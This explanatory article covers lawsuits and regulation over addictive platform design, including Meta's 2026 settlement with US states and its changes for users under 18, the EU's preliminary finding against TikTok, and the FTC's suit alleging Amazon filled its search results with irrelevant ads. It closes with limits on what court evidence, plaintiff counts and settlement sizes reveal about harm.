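A group of states sued Meta in 2023, after an investigation that followed the Wall Street Journal's reports on the Facebook documents, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The states accused Meta of deliberately designing addictive features and hiding the dangers. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. It ended in a settlement on 26 August, when Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years and to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. The judge approved the deal the same day, Law360 reports.

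| Change for users under 18 | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day by default, unless a parent lifts the limit | Total use |
| No use between midnight and 6 a.m. by default, unless a parent allows it | Total use |
| No notifications by default at night or during school hours | Notifications |
| Autoplay off by default | Autoplay |
| No counts of likes | Comparison with others |
| The option of a feed that is not personalised | The recommender |

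Most of these terms come from *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026). If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour. Involving Meta's rivals makes sense because when researchers made Facebook and Instagram less engaging in 2020, people spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

Only the last change in the table concerns how the feed chooses posts, and users have to select it themselves. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that this was a missed opportunity, since few people change their default settings. She would have preferred a recommender that users could direct by naming the subjects and people they want. *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Larry Magid, a safety advocate who advises Meta,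 switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and went back to the algorithm.

The settlement added much less evidence than a full trial would have. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had only begun to testify the evening before, and Zuckerberg did not testify. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, welcomed the new protections but told Jackson she would have preferred the public to hear more about "what Meta knew, when it knew it". An independent auditor will have extensive access to information at Meta, but to check compliance with the settlement rather than to reconstruct past decisions.

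### What regulators have alleged

European regulators can address recommenders more directly. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. It cited the "highly personalised" recommender, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and that people could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders. The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

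TikTok rejected the finding, which was preliminary, so the company could respond before any final decision. Fines under the act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission opened a similar investigation of Facebook and Instagram in May 2024 over concerns that their design and algorithms may stimulate addictive behaviour in children.

The act requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission doesn't have to prove what happened to any one child or separate TikTok's effects from everything else in that child's life. Even a final decision against TikTok could therefore be based on poor precautions, without any measure of how much harm the app had done.

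The US Federal Trade Commission and a group of states sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it crowded its search results with paid placements, including irrelevant ones that its own staff called "defects". According to the complaint, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more defects because the advertising brought in more than the company lost by making shopping worse.

If an irrelevant advertisement earns Amazon 10 cents each time it appears and costs it 4 cents in lost sales, Amazon gains 6 cents. The shopper's wasted time matters to this calculation only as far as it drives the shopper away. If the allegation is true, Amazon knowingly made its search results worse, and it would not have needed a system that planned ahead or looked like an agent to do so.

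The complaint also alleges that dissatisfied shoppers stay because Amazon is a monopoly and they have few good alternatives. The poor search results are used to support that argument, but the central charges concern how Amazon treats sellers on its site. A ruling for either side might therefore be based on Amazon's dealings with sellers and leave the claims about search results unresolved. Amazon denies breaking the law, and the judge scheduled a trial for February 2027.

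### Selected documents and unusual plaintiffs

In a trial, each side picks the documents that help its case. A company may also withhold communications with its lawyers, and the judge in Oakland raised concerns about how Meta was handling that right. Even an authentic document can mislead on its own. According to one of the best-known slides in the 2021 disclosures, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls, but the figure referred to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the same research, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. Facebook was also choosing favourable results, and the research relied on the girls' own judgments of how Instagram affected them, but the slide alone still gave a distorted picture.

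The people in these cases also differ from users in general. Court officials picked K.G.M.'s case at random as one of several test cases, but only from among people who had already decided to sue. Scientific American counted roughly 1,600 cases pending in California in March and more than 10,000 individual cases nationwide. Those totals depend on who found a lawyer and had a serious injury to complain of, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm among the many millions of people who use the apps.

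The size of a payment also does not measure the damage. Meta had put the theoretical penalties in the states' case at $1.4 trillion. Paying $17 billion would be worthwhile to avoid even a 1.3% chance of losing the full amount, so the company might have settled even if it thought the states were wrong.

Milder harm is also unlikely to lead to lawsuits. Someone who means to watch for 30 minutes every night and watches for 75 loses more than 270 hours a year, but has no injury that a lawyer would take on. A design could do that to millions of people without being challenged in court, while another that seriously injured a few hundred could cost its operator billions.
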